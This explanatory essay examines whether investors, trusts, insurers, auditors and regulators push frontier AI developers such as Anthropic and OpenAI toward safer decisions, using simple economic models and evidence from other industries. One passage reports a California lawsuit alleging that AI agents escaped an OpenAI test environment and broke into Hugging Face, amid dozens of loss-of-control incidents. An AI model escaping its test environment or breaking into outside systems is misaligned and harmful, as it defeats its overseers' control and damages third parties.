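# Do outside owners, auditors and regulators improve AI developers' safety decisions?

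## Who outside an AI developer has a stake in its safety, and what can they do?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, make most of their safety decisions in private. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of them. Managers at these companies decide what to test before a release, whether a bad result justifies a delay, and how quickly to fix reported faults.

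An external stakeholder is a person or body outside a company's management that owns part of the company, shares its losses or has a role in checking it. Many proposals for safer AI rely on such outsiders, on the assumption that an investor with money at risk, or an auditor who has seen internal records, will push managers to be more cautious. Whether that happens depends partly on the outsider's stake in the safety record, meaning what the outsider gains or loses when the company's safety improves or worsens, and on the outsider's power to act.

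### Owning a company and controlling it

Cash-flow rights are rights to a share of a company's profits or value. Control rights are rights to make its decisions or appoint the people who do. A company can give the two to different people, so someone's control need not match their share of the profits.

Suppose a cloud company pays $30 billion for non-voting shares that make up 30% of an AI developer. If the developer doubles in value, the cloud company gains $30 billion. If the developer's chief executive plans to release a model with a known fault, the cloud company can complain, but it has no say in choosing the directors who could stop the release. A charitable trust with one special share and no claim on profits may be able to replace those directors.

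Anthropic's actual arrangement is similar. When the company listed in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). A trust with no claim on the profits elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

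### The outsiders and their levers

Minority investors own less than half of the company and gain when its value rises. An accident costs them money if customers leave, courts award damages or a regulator halts a product. But under limited liability, they can lose no more than they invested. Much of the damage from an AI accident could also be external harm, which falls on people other than the company and its owners without the company paying for it.

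These investors can vote if their shares allow it, negotiate for a board seat, sell, or refuse to invest more. The effect of a refusal depends on the developer's finances. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, The Tech Portal reported, so no single investor could have quickly left it short of money. But it had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, so it could not ignore investors as a group for long.

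Controlling foundations and trusts exist to relieve that pressure. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain that investors may supply capital, but a body with a public mission keeps the final say over who runs the company. It does this mainly through its power to appoint and remove directors. These bodies differ in their financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes its trustees as financially disinterested, so a delayed release should cost them nothing. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board of OpenAI's commercial company, held equity and share rights in that company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About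 $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Because that money pays for the foundation's charitable work, even a mission-driven owner has a reason to care about growth.

Insulating a board from shareholders also has a drawback. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that boards that choose their own successors answer to nobody in particular, and that outsiders can do little if such a board drifts from or misjudges its mission.

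Business partners rent computing capacity to the developer, resell its models or build products on them. Often the same firm also owns shares in the developer and sells rival models. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing capacity, and sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Microsoft made $10 billion in revenue from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, nearly 11% of its total, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*.

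A partner on these terms wants the developer to sell a lot and to avoid an accident that drives away customers they share. An accident at a rival, though, may send some of those customers to the partner's own models. To influence the developer, the partner can withhold computing capacity, stop offering a model or demand changes before it renews the contract, where the contract allows.

Insurers have a more direct stake in safety because they pay claims for accidents, up to the limit of the policy. That limit is usually small compared with the developer's potential liability. The insurer Munich Re offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while specialists in AI risk put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5%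 of a $10 billion loss. Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

An insurer can raise the premium, attach conditions, exclude a type of loss or refuse to sell. Before setting terms, it often runs simulations to see how likely a model is to err, which Hindustan Times calls a de facto audit. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with the policyholder, who may or may not respond by taking more care.

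In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the company nor its customer checks the company's claims and practices against a standard. An evaluator may do something narrower, such as testing whether one model can help with a cyberattack. Auditors and evaluators depend on fees or grants and on their reputation, and they neither own nor insure the developer. Missing a fault damages their reputation, but if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can lose its next contract by writing an unwelcome report.

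Outside assessors can influence a developer through their access to it and by publishing what they find, but the developer has some control over both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who want much deeper audits, observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that do open their internal records can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its results. Embedded evaluators are one attempt to overcome these limits. They are outside assessors who work inside a developer for a time, with access to its systems and staff.

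Regulators, attorneys general and courts can compel a company to hand over documents, fine it and order it to change its conduct, which no private outsider can do. They have no share in its profits, but officials answer to voters for the economy as well as for accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment helped California turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

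That lawsuit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is an example of how these powers are used. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled when the first reports were published.

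California wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Unless a court counted far more violations, the requested order to change OpenAI's testing would matter much more than the penalties.

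Regulators have weaknesses too. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect them to know less than the companies they regulate and to struggle to oversee research that can move abroad. They also worry about capture, where regulators serve the interests of the companies they regulate.

### From a known risk to a repaired fault

For any of these outsiders to make a developer safer, five things have to happen in order:

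1. The outsider learns of a risk.
2. The outsider wants the company to reduce it.
3. The outsider has leverage over the company.
4. The company decides differently as a result.
5. The company repairs the fault.

If any of the five steps fails, outsiders have no effect, so even those who look fairly strong at every step can have a modest effect overall. Suppose each step succeeds four times in five once the earlier ones have succeeded (again an invented figure). The whole sequence then succeeds about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

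Outsiders may never learn of a risk. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The 80 are the company's own reports of lost control, which is a wider category than confirmed attacks. If the numbers are right, an insurer or shareholder who relied on public statements would have known of about a third of the incidents.

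Outsiders who know about a risk may not want the company to act on it. A reseller that earns more with each sale can reasonably prefer an early release with a small risk to a later one without it, especially if strangers would bear most of the harm.

People who want a developer to change can do little without leverage, and formal rights don't reliably show who has it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft promptly hired him and his co-founder Greg Brockman, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein have no doubt that many of OpenAI's leading researchers would have followed. Altman was back in his post within a week.

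Managers who do feel outside pressure often have easier ways to respond than changing a safety decision. They can look for a more lenient auditor, narrow the scope of a test, go without insurance or pay the fine. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to sign off early so that a product can meet its launch date, and managers have to weigh an outsider's recommendation against the same date.

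A developer may sincerely decide to fix a fault and still fail to fix it. Engineers may block one way of triggering the fault and miss another, or the fault may return in a later version of the model. AI systems change so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

Developers sometimes act on what outside testers find. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems before release that the developers then addressed. It is hard to know how many of those problems the developers would have found themselves.

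### What counts as an improvement

The most direct sign of improvement is fewer harms, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because serious accidents are rare and the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. A developer that installs better monitoring may report more incidents the next year even if it has become safer.

A second measure is whether the company delays, restricts or abandons a model that it would otherwise have released as planned. This is hard to establish because companies delay products for many reasons and do not always give the real one. A delay at one developer may also do little for the public if a less careful rival releases a similar model instead.

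Remediation time, the time between the report of a fault and its repair, is easier to measure because both events are dated. A comparison is fair only if the repairs work and the faults are of similar severity. Otherwise, a company could improve its average by rushing through trivial faults.

A new policy or signed pledge is not by itself evidence of safer conduct. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the promise was easy to make, and it becomes evidence only when the company holds back a model it would otherwise have released. Anthropic's legal form is not enough by itself either. As a public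 benefit corporation, it must weigh the public interest alongside its shareholders' returns, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that such duties do little to stop a company that treats the public interest as a pretext.

Even when an improvement is real, the outsider may not have caused it. If insured companies have fewer accidents than uninsured ones, insurance may have made them more careful, or insurers may have picked clients that were already careful. The second explanation is a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from which companies outsiders chose rather than from any change they caused.

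A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the treatment by lottery. If a lottery decides which factories an inspector visits, the visited and unvisited groups should have similar proportions of careful and careless factories. Researchers can then attribute a later difference in injuries to the visits, after allowing for chance.

When researchers can't assign companies at random, they look for a natural experiment, which is a change that affected some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to their safety. A new inspection law in one state but not its neighbour might qualify if accident rates in the two states followed the same trend before the law and nothing else changed in only one of them at the same time.

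## When does an outsider want more safety than the managers do?

Outsiders will press a developer to be more careful only if they want more safety than its managers do. A simple model helps show which outsiders do.

Suppose a developer can release a new AI model now or delay it for more testing. The delay costs the developer C in lost sales and lowers the chance of a serious accident by d. An accident would destroy the developer's whole value, V, and do external harm H to everyone else. An investor owns a share a of the developer and bears a share b of the external harm, perhaps because it also owns banks and power companies that the accident would disrupt. The investor's expected gain from the delay is:

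gain = a(dV − C) + bdH

The first term is the investor's share of the delay's effect on the developer. The second is the investor's share of the external harm the delay avoids.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that V is $1,000 billion, C is $20 billion, d is 0.01 (one percentage point) and H is $20,000 billion. The delay saves the developer an expected $10 billion (1% of its value) but costs it $20 billion, so its owners as a group lose a net $10 billion. Everyone else avoids an expected $200 billion of harm. The delay is clearly worthwhile overall, but whether a given investor wants it depends on a and b.

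| Investor's share of the developer (a) | Gain from delay if b = 0 | Gain from delay if b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$0.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| 10% | −$1 billion | +$1 billion |
| 20% | −$2 billion | $0 |
| 30% | −$3 billion | −$1 billion |

With these numbers, an investor wants the delay only if its share of the external harm is more than a twentieth of its share of the developer. An investor that bears 1% of the harm therefore favours the delay if it owns less than 20% of the developer and opposes it if it owns more. One that bears none of the harm opposes the delay however much it owns, so a larger stake doesn't by itself make an investor want more safety.

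The result would change if the delay lowered the chance of an accident by more than two percentage points. The expected saving would exceed the delay's $20 billion cost, and every owner would want the delay, including managers who own shares. An outsider would then improve the decision only if the managers had misjudged the risk or had reasons of their own to hurry. For example, if the managers believe the delay removes one percentage point of risk and an investor believes it removes three, even a purely financial investor with a 5% stake expects to gain $0.5 billion from it. The investor could also be the one who underestimates the risk.

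### Limited liability and harm that nobody pays for

Limited liability is one reason why b is often close to zero. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains how it can make risk attractive to the owners of a company with debts. Suppose a company owes $80 and must choose between a project that returns $100 for certain and one that returns either $160 or nothing, with equal chances. The safe project leaves the shareholders $20. The gamble leaves them $40 on average, even though its average total return is $20 lower, because the lenders' average repayment falls from $80 to $40.

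Lenders can anticipate this, so they charge more interest or limit risk in the loan terms. Strangers whom an AI accident would harm can do neither, because they have no contract with the developer.

Courts could in principle make the developer pay for the harm afterwards. But a company can't pay more than it has, a problem Shavell (1986) analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. If potential injurers own less than the harm they might do, the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to take care. In the model, the accident destroys the developer's value, so a court would have nothing left to take. Even if the business survived and a court took all of it, the developer would lose at most $1,000 billion. The delay would still save it only an expected $10 billion, and it would still prefer to release. Liability alone would change the decision only for a developer worth more than $2,000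 billion.

One remedy is to let only companies with enough assets do the dangerous work, and another is to require them to insure. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found drawbacks in both. An asset rule can keep out companies whose work would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe how careful the company is, but it weakens the incentive when the insurer can't, because the company has passed on its losses and taking more care doesn't lower its premium. The developer in the model would also need about $1,000 billion of cover to bring its potential loss up to $2,000 billion. That much cover is 20,000 times the $50 million that Munich Re offers for errors by AI models.

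### Owners who want more than profit

We have so far assumed that the investor cares only about money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that many shareholders also care about what their company does to other people. The traditional reply, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, is that the company should make as much money as it can and let shareholders spend their gains on good causes. Hart and Zingales answer that this works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. For example, a Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings can't do as much good by donating her share of the profit on high-capacity gun magazines as Walmart could by not selling them.

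Shareholders would find it even harder to undo a catastrophic AI accident with their dividends. In the model, the delay costs every shareholder a net 1% of their holding, so someone with $10,000 in shares loses $100, while the delay spares strangers an expected $200 billion of harm. Many people would probably accept that if asked, and Hart and Zingales want companies to ask them through shareholder votes. But small savers often own shares through funds, whose managers cast the votes. A small shareholder also has little reason to study whether the delay removes 1% of risk or 0.01%, since one vote almost never decides the result.

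A trustee with no shares loses nothing from a delay, so any concern for the public is enough reason to favour one. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that this makes trustees effective. Investors and technology partners supply the money and computing power that a developer needs, so even a trustee who cares only about the public may give in to them rather than let the company fail. Trustees also tend to know less about the product than the founders do, and a company can behave unsafely because nobody noticed a problem, not only because somebody put profit first. In the model, the public gains from a delay only if it costs less than $210 billion, the expected value of the avoided damage to the developer and everyone else. A trustee with no shares also has no financial reason to reject a delay that costs more than that.

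OpenAI began as a pure nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn, partly so that they would press less hard for profit. Weiss argues that a cap could make owners less willing to give up money now for a safer and more valuable company later, because they would receive less of the increase. In the model, this depends on how high the cap is. If an investor's 5% stake is worth $50 billion but the investor can collect only $30 billion, a delay that lowers the stake's value to $49 billion costs the investor nothing. An accident would cost the investor the full $30 billion. If the delay makes an accident one percentage point less likely, this investor gains $0.3 billion on average, while an uncapped investor would lose $0.5 billion. Weiss's concern applies when safety work mainly makes an already successful company more valuable.

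Caps and share prices matter less to big technology companies. Weiss notes that these companies often invest to get early access to technology and talent or to build markets for their own products. Such an investor might hold 5% of the developer and bear 1% of the external harm, and so gain $1.5 billion from the delay. If the delay also cost it $2 billion in profit on computing services, it would lose $0.5 billion overall and oppose the delay.

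### Owners of the whole market

Large index and pension funds own shares in nearly every listed company, so when one company harms others, the funds bear part of the loss. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that such a fund should want to curb the harm whenever its share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit to the other companies in its portfolio, which is the same test as in the model.

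Condon's example is the asset manager BlackRock, which held shares in the oil companies Chevron and Exxon. She supposes that BlackRock forces each company to cut emissions by 40%, and that each company's share price falls by 20% as a result, so BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on its shares. She then uses an economic model of climate change to estimate that the cuts would prevent $9.7 billion of damage to the rest of BlackRock's portfolio over a century, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. Condon calls the calculation an oversimplification. A damage estimate about 35% lower would wipe out the gain.

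Suppose a fund like this owns 5% of the developer in the AI model and 5% of the other companies, and half of the external harm falls on those companies. The fund then bears 2.5% of the external harm and gains $4.5 billion from the delay. It bears none of the half that falls on people and governments. Condon accepts that even a fully diversified investor won't want as much protection as the public needs.

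The fund's managers also keep very little of that gain. If they charge savers 0.1% of assets a year, an extra $4.5 billion in the fund brings them $4.5 million a year, which would have to pay for staff to study AI testing and argue with the developer. Condon acknowledges that many scholars think institutional investors lack the means and the incentive to intervene. These investors rarely own more than 10% of any company, so much of the benefit from their effort goes to other shareholders. She answers that the gain across a whole portfolio can justify the effort, and that funds can share the work. By 2019, 360 investors had joined Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses companies to cut emissions. Economists have begun to measure whether this kind of ownership changes what companies do.

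An asset manager may also run both a fund of technology shares and a fund that holds the whole market. It owes a duty to savers in both, but a vote for delay could help those in the whole-market fund and hurt those in the technology fund. A pension fund that pays all its members from one portfolio doesn't have this conflict.

Diversification can also make investors less cautious than managers. A chief executive whose career and fortune depend on one company has a lot to lose if it collapses, while a fund that owns thousands of companies would lose little. If an accident would hurt only the developer, the fund may well want it to take more risk. The argument that diversified owners want more safety than managers therefore depends on accidents that would also hurt other companies they own.

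An investor that also owns the developer's rivals may want a delay for reasons other than safety. Suppose half of the $20 billion in lost sales goes to rivals, and an investor with 5% of the developer owns 20% of them. Its share of the diverted sales is $2 billion. Even if it bears none of the external harm, it now gains $1.5 billion from the delay. But it would still gain $1 billion if the extra testing did nothing to prevent accidents. Its motive is the diverted sales, so it could lose interest in a pause that applied to every developer at once. If the rivals are less careful, the delay may even send customers to a more dangerous product.

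Condon recognises this danger. Owners who would gain from less pollution would also gain if competing companies stopped undercutting one another's prices. When investors get oil companies to produce less, consumers pay more, much as they would under a carbon tax, but the companies keep the money. *A Welfare Function for Shareholder Engagement* (2021), a published comment on her article, also treats the power of these investors and the threat to competition as important questions.

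### Bostrom's case for wide ownership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) takes the idea of broad ownership further. He proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The companies would operate under government safety rules, and their shares would be on sale to people, funds and governments around the world. Governments would also promise not to seize the companies.

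Much of his case concerns fairness and peace. A project owned by the US government would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership, and rival countries might be a little less inclined to race if they could buy shares. He also thinks investors would trust established property law more than a new international body. On safety, he argues that AGI would affect shareholders' lives so deeply that their interests beyond profit would plausibly influence the company more than in a typical firm.

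The model supports him in an ideal case. If all eight billion people on Earth owned equal shares and faced equal shares of the harm, everyone would vote for the delay, because it would cost each person $1.25 as a shareholder and save each an expected $25 as a potential victim.

Real share ownership is far from equal. Bostrom himself puts the Gini coefficient of world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). Three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom's illustrative share structure would also let founders hold stock with 1,000 votes a share. Votes would be concentrated among people whose share of the developer is far larger than their share of the harm would be.

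Bostrom describes the proposal as "basically the status quo" and doesn't claim much confidence in it. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, some critics object that the proposal does nothing about AI that escapes control and doesn't build towards a pause. Bostrom replies that governments could extend it to cover most such problems, though a pause would need a different proposal. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, objects that it would reward the founders and early investors who raised the risk. Bostrom answers that governments could tax their gains more heavily, as long as the rates stayed well short of confiscation.

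In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader raised an objection that matters more for safety, arguing that a person who owns part of a leading developer loses money by criticising it or by lobbying for rules that would lower its value. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares because they will then defend the companies against seizure, but the same shares would give them a reason to resist a compulsory delay. A politician with $1 million in the model's developer would lose $10,000 by voting for a delay.

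Bostrom relies on government rules to deal with external harm. He described a "dual veto" in replies to readers of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong: a project goes ahead only if both the company and its host government want it. A reader pointed out that strict rules would make the plan less acceptable to today's companies, and that their consent is one of the plan's selling points. Bostrom thought they would still prefer it to nationalisation or closure. He may be right, but the protection would then come from the regulator, and wide ownership could make the regulator's job harder.

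Another reader suggested adding a liability rule from the economist Robin Hanson. Under it, a developer would pay D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to victims, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs, such as intentional deception by the AI, contributed to the accident. With M close to zero, F at 2 and three warning signs, a developer would owe about $80 billion for an accident that did $10 billion of harm. The developer in the model could pay that, but it couldn't pay for a catastrophe. The rule would therefore have to influence the developer through liability for smaller accidents that happen before a catastrophe, if there are any.

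### Auditors, regulators and collusion

Auditors and regulators usually have no shares in the developer, so they face different temptations. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault. Reporting it will lose the auditor $10 million in future profit from the client, while staying silent will cost $100 million in lost reputation if the fault later becomes public. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected cost of silence is $5 million, which is less than the loss from reporting, but at 20% it is $20 million, which is more. An auditor with these incentives will be least reliable about the faults that are hardest for anyone else to find.

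Regulators can have the opposite bias. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will face hearings and bad press, but if the same official delays a safe model for a year, the people it would have helped may never know. So the official might demand a delay that costs $300 billion, even if it stops being worthwhile above $210 billion. This fear of blame is strongest where an official has to approve each release. Where developers can release models without approval, officials have less to answer for and may worry more about driving away an industry that pays a lot of tax.

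A monitor can also collude with the company it monitors. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an employer, a worker and a supervisor who sometimes finds hard evidence about the worker's productivity. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker can pay the supervisor to report finding nothing. To prevent this, the employer must make reporting the evidence worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay to hide it, or reduce what the worker gains from hiding it.

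In the AI model, a bad test result that forces a delay costs the developer's owners $10 billion, so they would pay up to that much to hide it. Open bribery is illegal, and a promise of future contracts or a well-paid job is a clumsy substitute. But if favours worth even 1% of that sum reached the auditor, the auditor would need to gain $100 million from reporting honestly to match them. Making the favours harder to deliver is probably cheaper than rewarding honesty on that scale. Someone other than the developer could choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement researchers have tested in a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. Governments could also bar inspectors from working for developers for some years after leaving the job. A second, independent monitor would help too, because the developer would have to buy the silence of both.

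Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont later applied similar reasoning to regulators, where this kind of collusion is a form of capture. Capture can also happen without a secret bargain, because officials who depend on a company for technical explanations may come to see the risks as the company does. The company also has more reason to keep talking to them than the public does. In the model, the delay would cost a few large owners billions of dollars each. The benefit is much larger in total but comes to only about $25 a person, so hardly anyone would hire a lobbyist to secure it.

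## Do outside owners make companies safer in other industries?

Companies change hands often enough for researchers to measure how new owners affect safety. Suppose injuries fall from 7 to 5 per 100 workers at factories with a new owner, and from 7 to 6 at similar factories without one. Researchers would attribute the extra fall of 1 per 100 to the new owner. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sale. Buyers choose which companies to buy, so the groups may have been on different trends anyway. This problem, known as a selection effect, is a concern in most of this research.

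### Private-equity takeovers

Private-equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, run them for some years and then sell them. As full owners, they can replace managers and set budgets, so if outside owners affect safety at all, the effect should be visible in the companies these firms buy.

Safety improved at American factories, warehouses and shops after private-equity firms bought the companies that owned them. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared 395 workplaces of 114 listed companies bought between 1997 and 2007 with workplaces that had no such takeover, matching each to up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Annual injuries per 100 employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00 more than at the matched workplaces, which is 11% to 15% of the rate before the takeover. The fall began in the second year and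 lasted until at least the fourth.

Employers report these injuries themselves, so new owners may only have discouraged reporting, without making work safer. Inspection records make that less likely. Government inspectors found a serious violation in 33% of surprise visits before the takeovers, and afterwards that share fell by a fifth to a third relative to comparison workplaces. The buyers also don't seem to have lowered injury rates simply by cutting dangerous jobs. They reduced employment by 13% at the average workplace, but by more where injury rates were already low.

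Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more data and watched operations more closely. But the improvement wasn't linked to new directors or a new board chair, and it was, if anything, smaller where the chief executive was replaced. The main weakness of this evidence is that private-equity firms may pick companies whose operations are easy to fix. Injuries didn't change after takeovers of companies that were already private, although that sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

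The results for nursing homes are much worse. Private-equity firms owned less than 1% of America's skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) estimates that private-equity ownership raises patients' mortality by 11%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, 111 would die under private-equity ownership. An earlier draft of the paper covered more than 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, and private-equity firms bought 1,674 of them, according to Better Care Playbook.

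Nursing homes admitted lower-risk patients after a private-equity takeover, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. The 2021 draft of *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* uses distance to get around this problem. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and whether the nearest one has a private-equity owner should have little to do with how ill they are. Comparing patients by how close they live to a private-equity home therefore gets closer to the effect of the home itself.

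The method assumes that distance affects survival only through the choice of home. The 11% figure applies only to patients whose choice depends on distance, and Gupta and colleagues write of harm to "a subset of patients". The other changes they found make the result more believable. In the 2021 draft, nursing hours fell by 3%, billing per stay rose by 19%, and patients became 50% more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, which doctors generally avoid giving to older people.

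Patients also came to more harm in hospitals after private-equity firms bought them. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared about 662,000 stays at 51 such hospitals with 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals. All the patients had Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans. Falls, infections and other harms rose by 25.4% at the bought hospitals relative to the others. HealthDay (2023) reported that infections at the site of an operation doubled at the bought hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays, even though they did 8.1% less surgery.

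Deaths in these hospitals decreased by 3.4% on average over the same period, with no difference 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues attribute the decrease to the hospitals transferring more patients elsewhere, according to Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital*. They think staffing cuts may explain the extra infections and patient falls, but they infer this from private-equity firms' actions at other hospitals and clinics. Follow-up was also short. A third of the hospitals had three years of data both before and after the sale, and the rest had about two, according to NIHCM (2024).

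### Reactors, coal mines and profit forecasts

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners earned money only by selling electricity on the market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety. Others expected them to run the reactors more carefully because shutdowns would be expensive. At a hypothetical price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose $960,000 in sales for each day it was shut down.

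In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that weren't. After the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. Her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, says only that safety didn't worsen and may have improved.

Later evidence better supports the cautious version. Lei and Tsai (2019, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*) reanalyzed the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns, a standard measure of reactor safety. After they corrected what they saw as errors in data and method, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less statistically significant. Emergency shutdowns also cost the owner money immediately, unlike some other safety problems. No American reactor had a major accident in these years, so the studies can't directly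 measure whether the sales changed the chance of a disaster.

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) reports that American coal mines became more dangerous after passing from private to listed owners. Safety got worse mainly where productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated where shareholders probably find it hard to see what managers are doing, and where the previous owner had strong local ties. Managers may have raised output at the expense of precautions because investors can see output but not precautions. Listed companies may also have bought the mines where they saw the most room to raise output.

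Stock-market pressure can also affect safety without a sale. A company's share price may fall sharply when its profit misses analysts' forecasts. eBay's fell by 22% after it missed by one cent a share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) therefore looked at companies that had met or just beaten forecasts, since some of them had probably strained to do so. The data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011.

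Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten their forecasts than at companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured in a year at the first group, compared with one in 27 at the others. The companies with more injuries had also given employees more work and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include spending on safety. The study did not use a natural experiment, so the link may have another cause. For example, a rush of orders could raise both profits and injuries, although it wouldn't explain the spending cuts.

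### Activist shareholders

Some investors buy a small part of a company and then press its managers to change course. In *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, Akey and Appel (2020) used US Environmental Protection Agency records to measure how pollution changed when hedge funds did this. Toxic chemical emissions fell by 17% at the targeted companies' plants.

Most of that fall seems to have come from companies producing less. Emissions per unit of output fell by only 8%, which implies that output fell by about 10% (0.83 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.90). Akey and Appel found no sign that companies had put more effort into pollution control. If customers bought the missing goods from another factory, some of the pollution moved there. Institutional Investor's *Are Hedge Funds Good at Being Green* reports that another study of hedge funds, by Chu and Zhao, suggests target companies may close or sell their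 dirty plants. The plants they sell can go on polluting under new owners.

Hedge funds also choose their targets carefully, which can make their activism look more beneficial than it is. *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Baker, 2021) compared targets with companies that resembled them beforehand and found no evidence of better operating performance, although many earlier studies had found that companies performed better after an activist arrived. Baker did find less investment and fewer jobs, which fits Akey and Appel's finding that output fell.

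In *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2026), Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma found that companies targeted by a large pension fund's campaign also cut their emissions, but did so by spending more on pollution control. The researchers ruled out lower production and plant closures as explanations. Air quality improved near the plants, and the companies acted on the fund's specific demands.

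The companies' financial performance suffered, but an earlier draft reported no such cost, so this finding is less settled than the fall in pollution. A co-author told Rice Business that the decline was slight and that the study's window of about three years may be too short to show all the financial benefits. If the cost is real, the study supports Hart and Zingales's view that shareholders can want more from a company than profit, and shows that they sometimes get it. But the study covers only one fund's campaign, and the fund chose its own targets.

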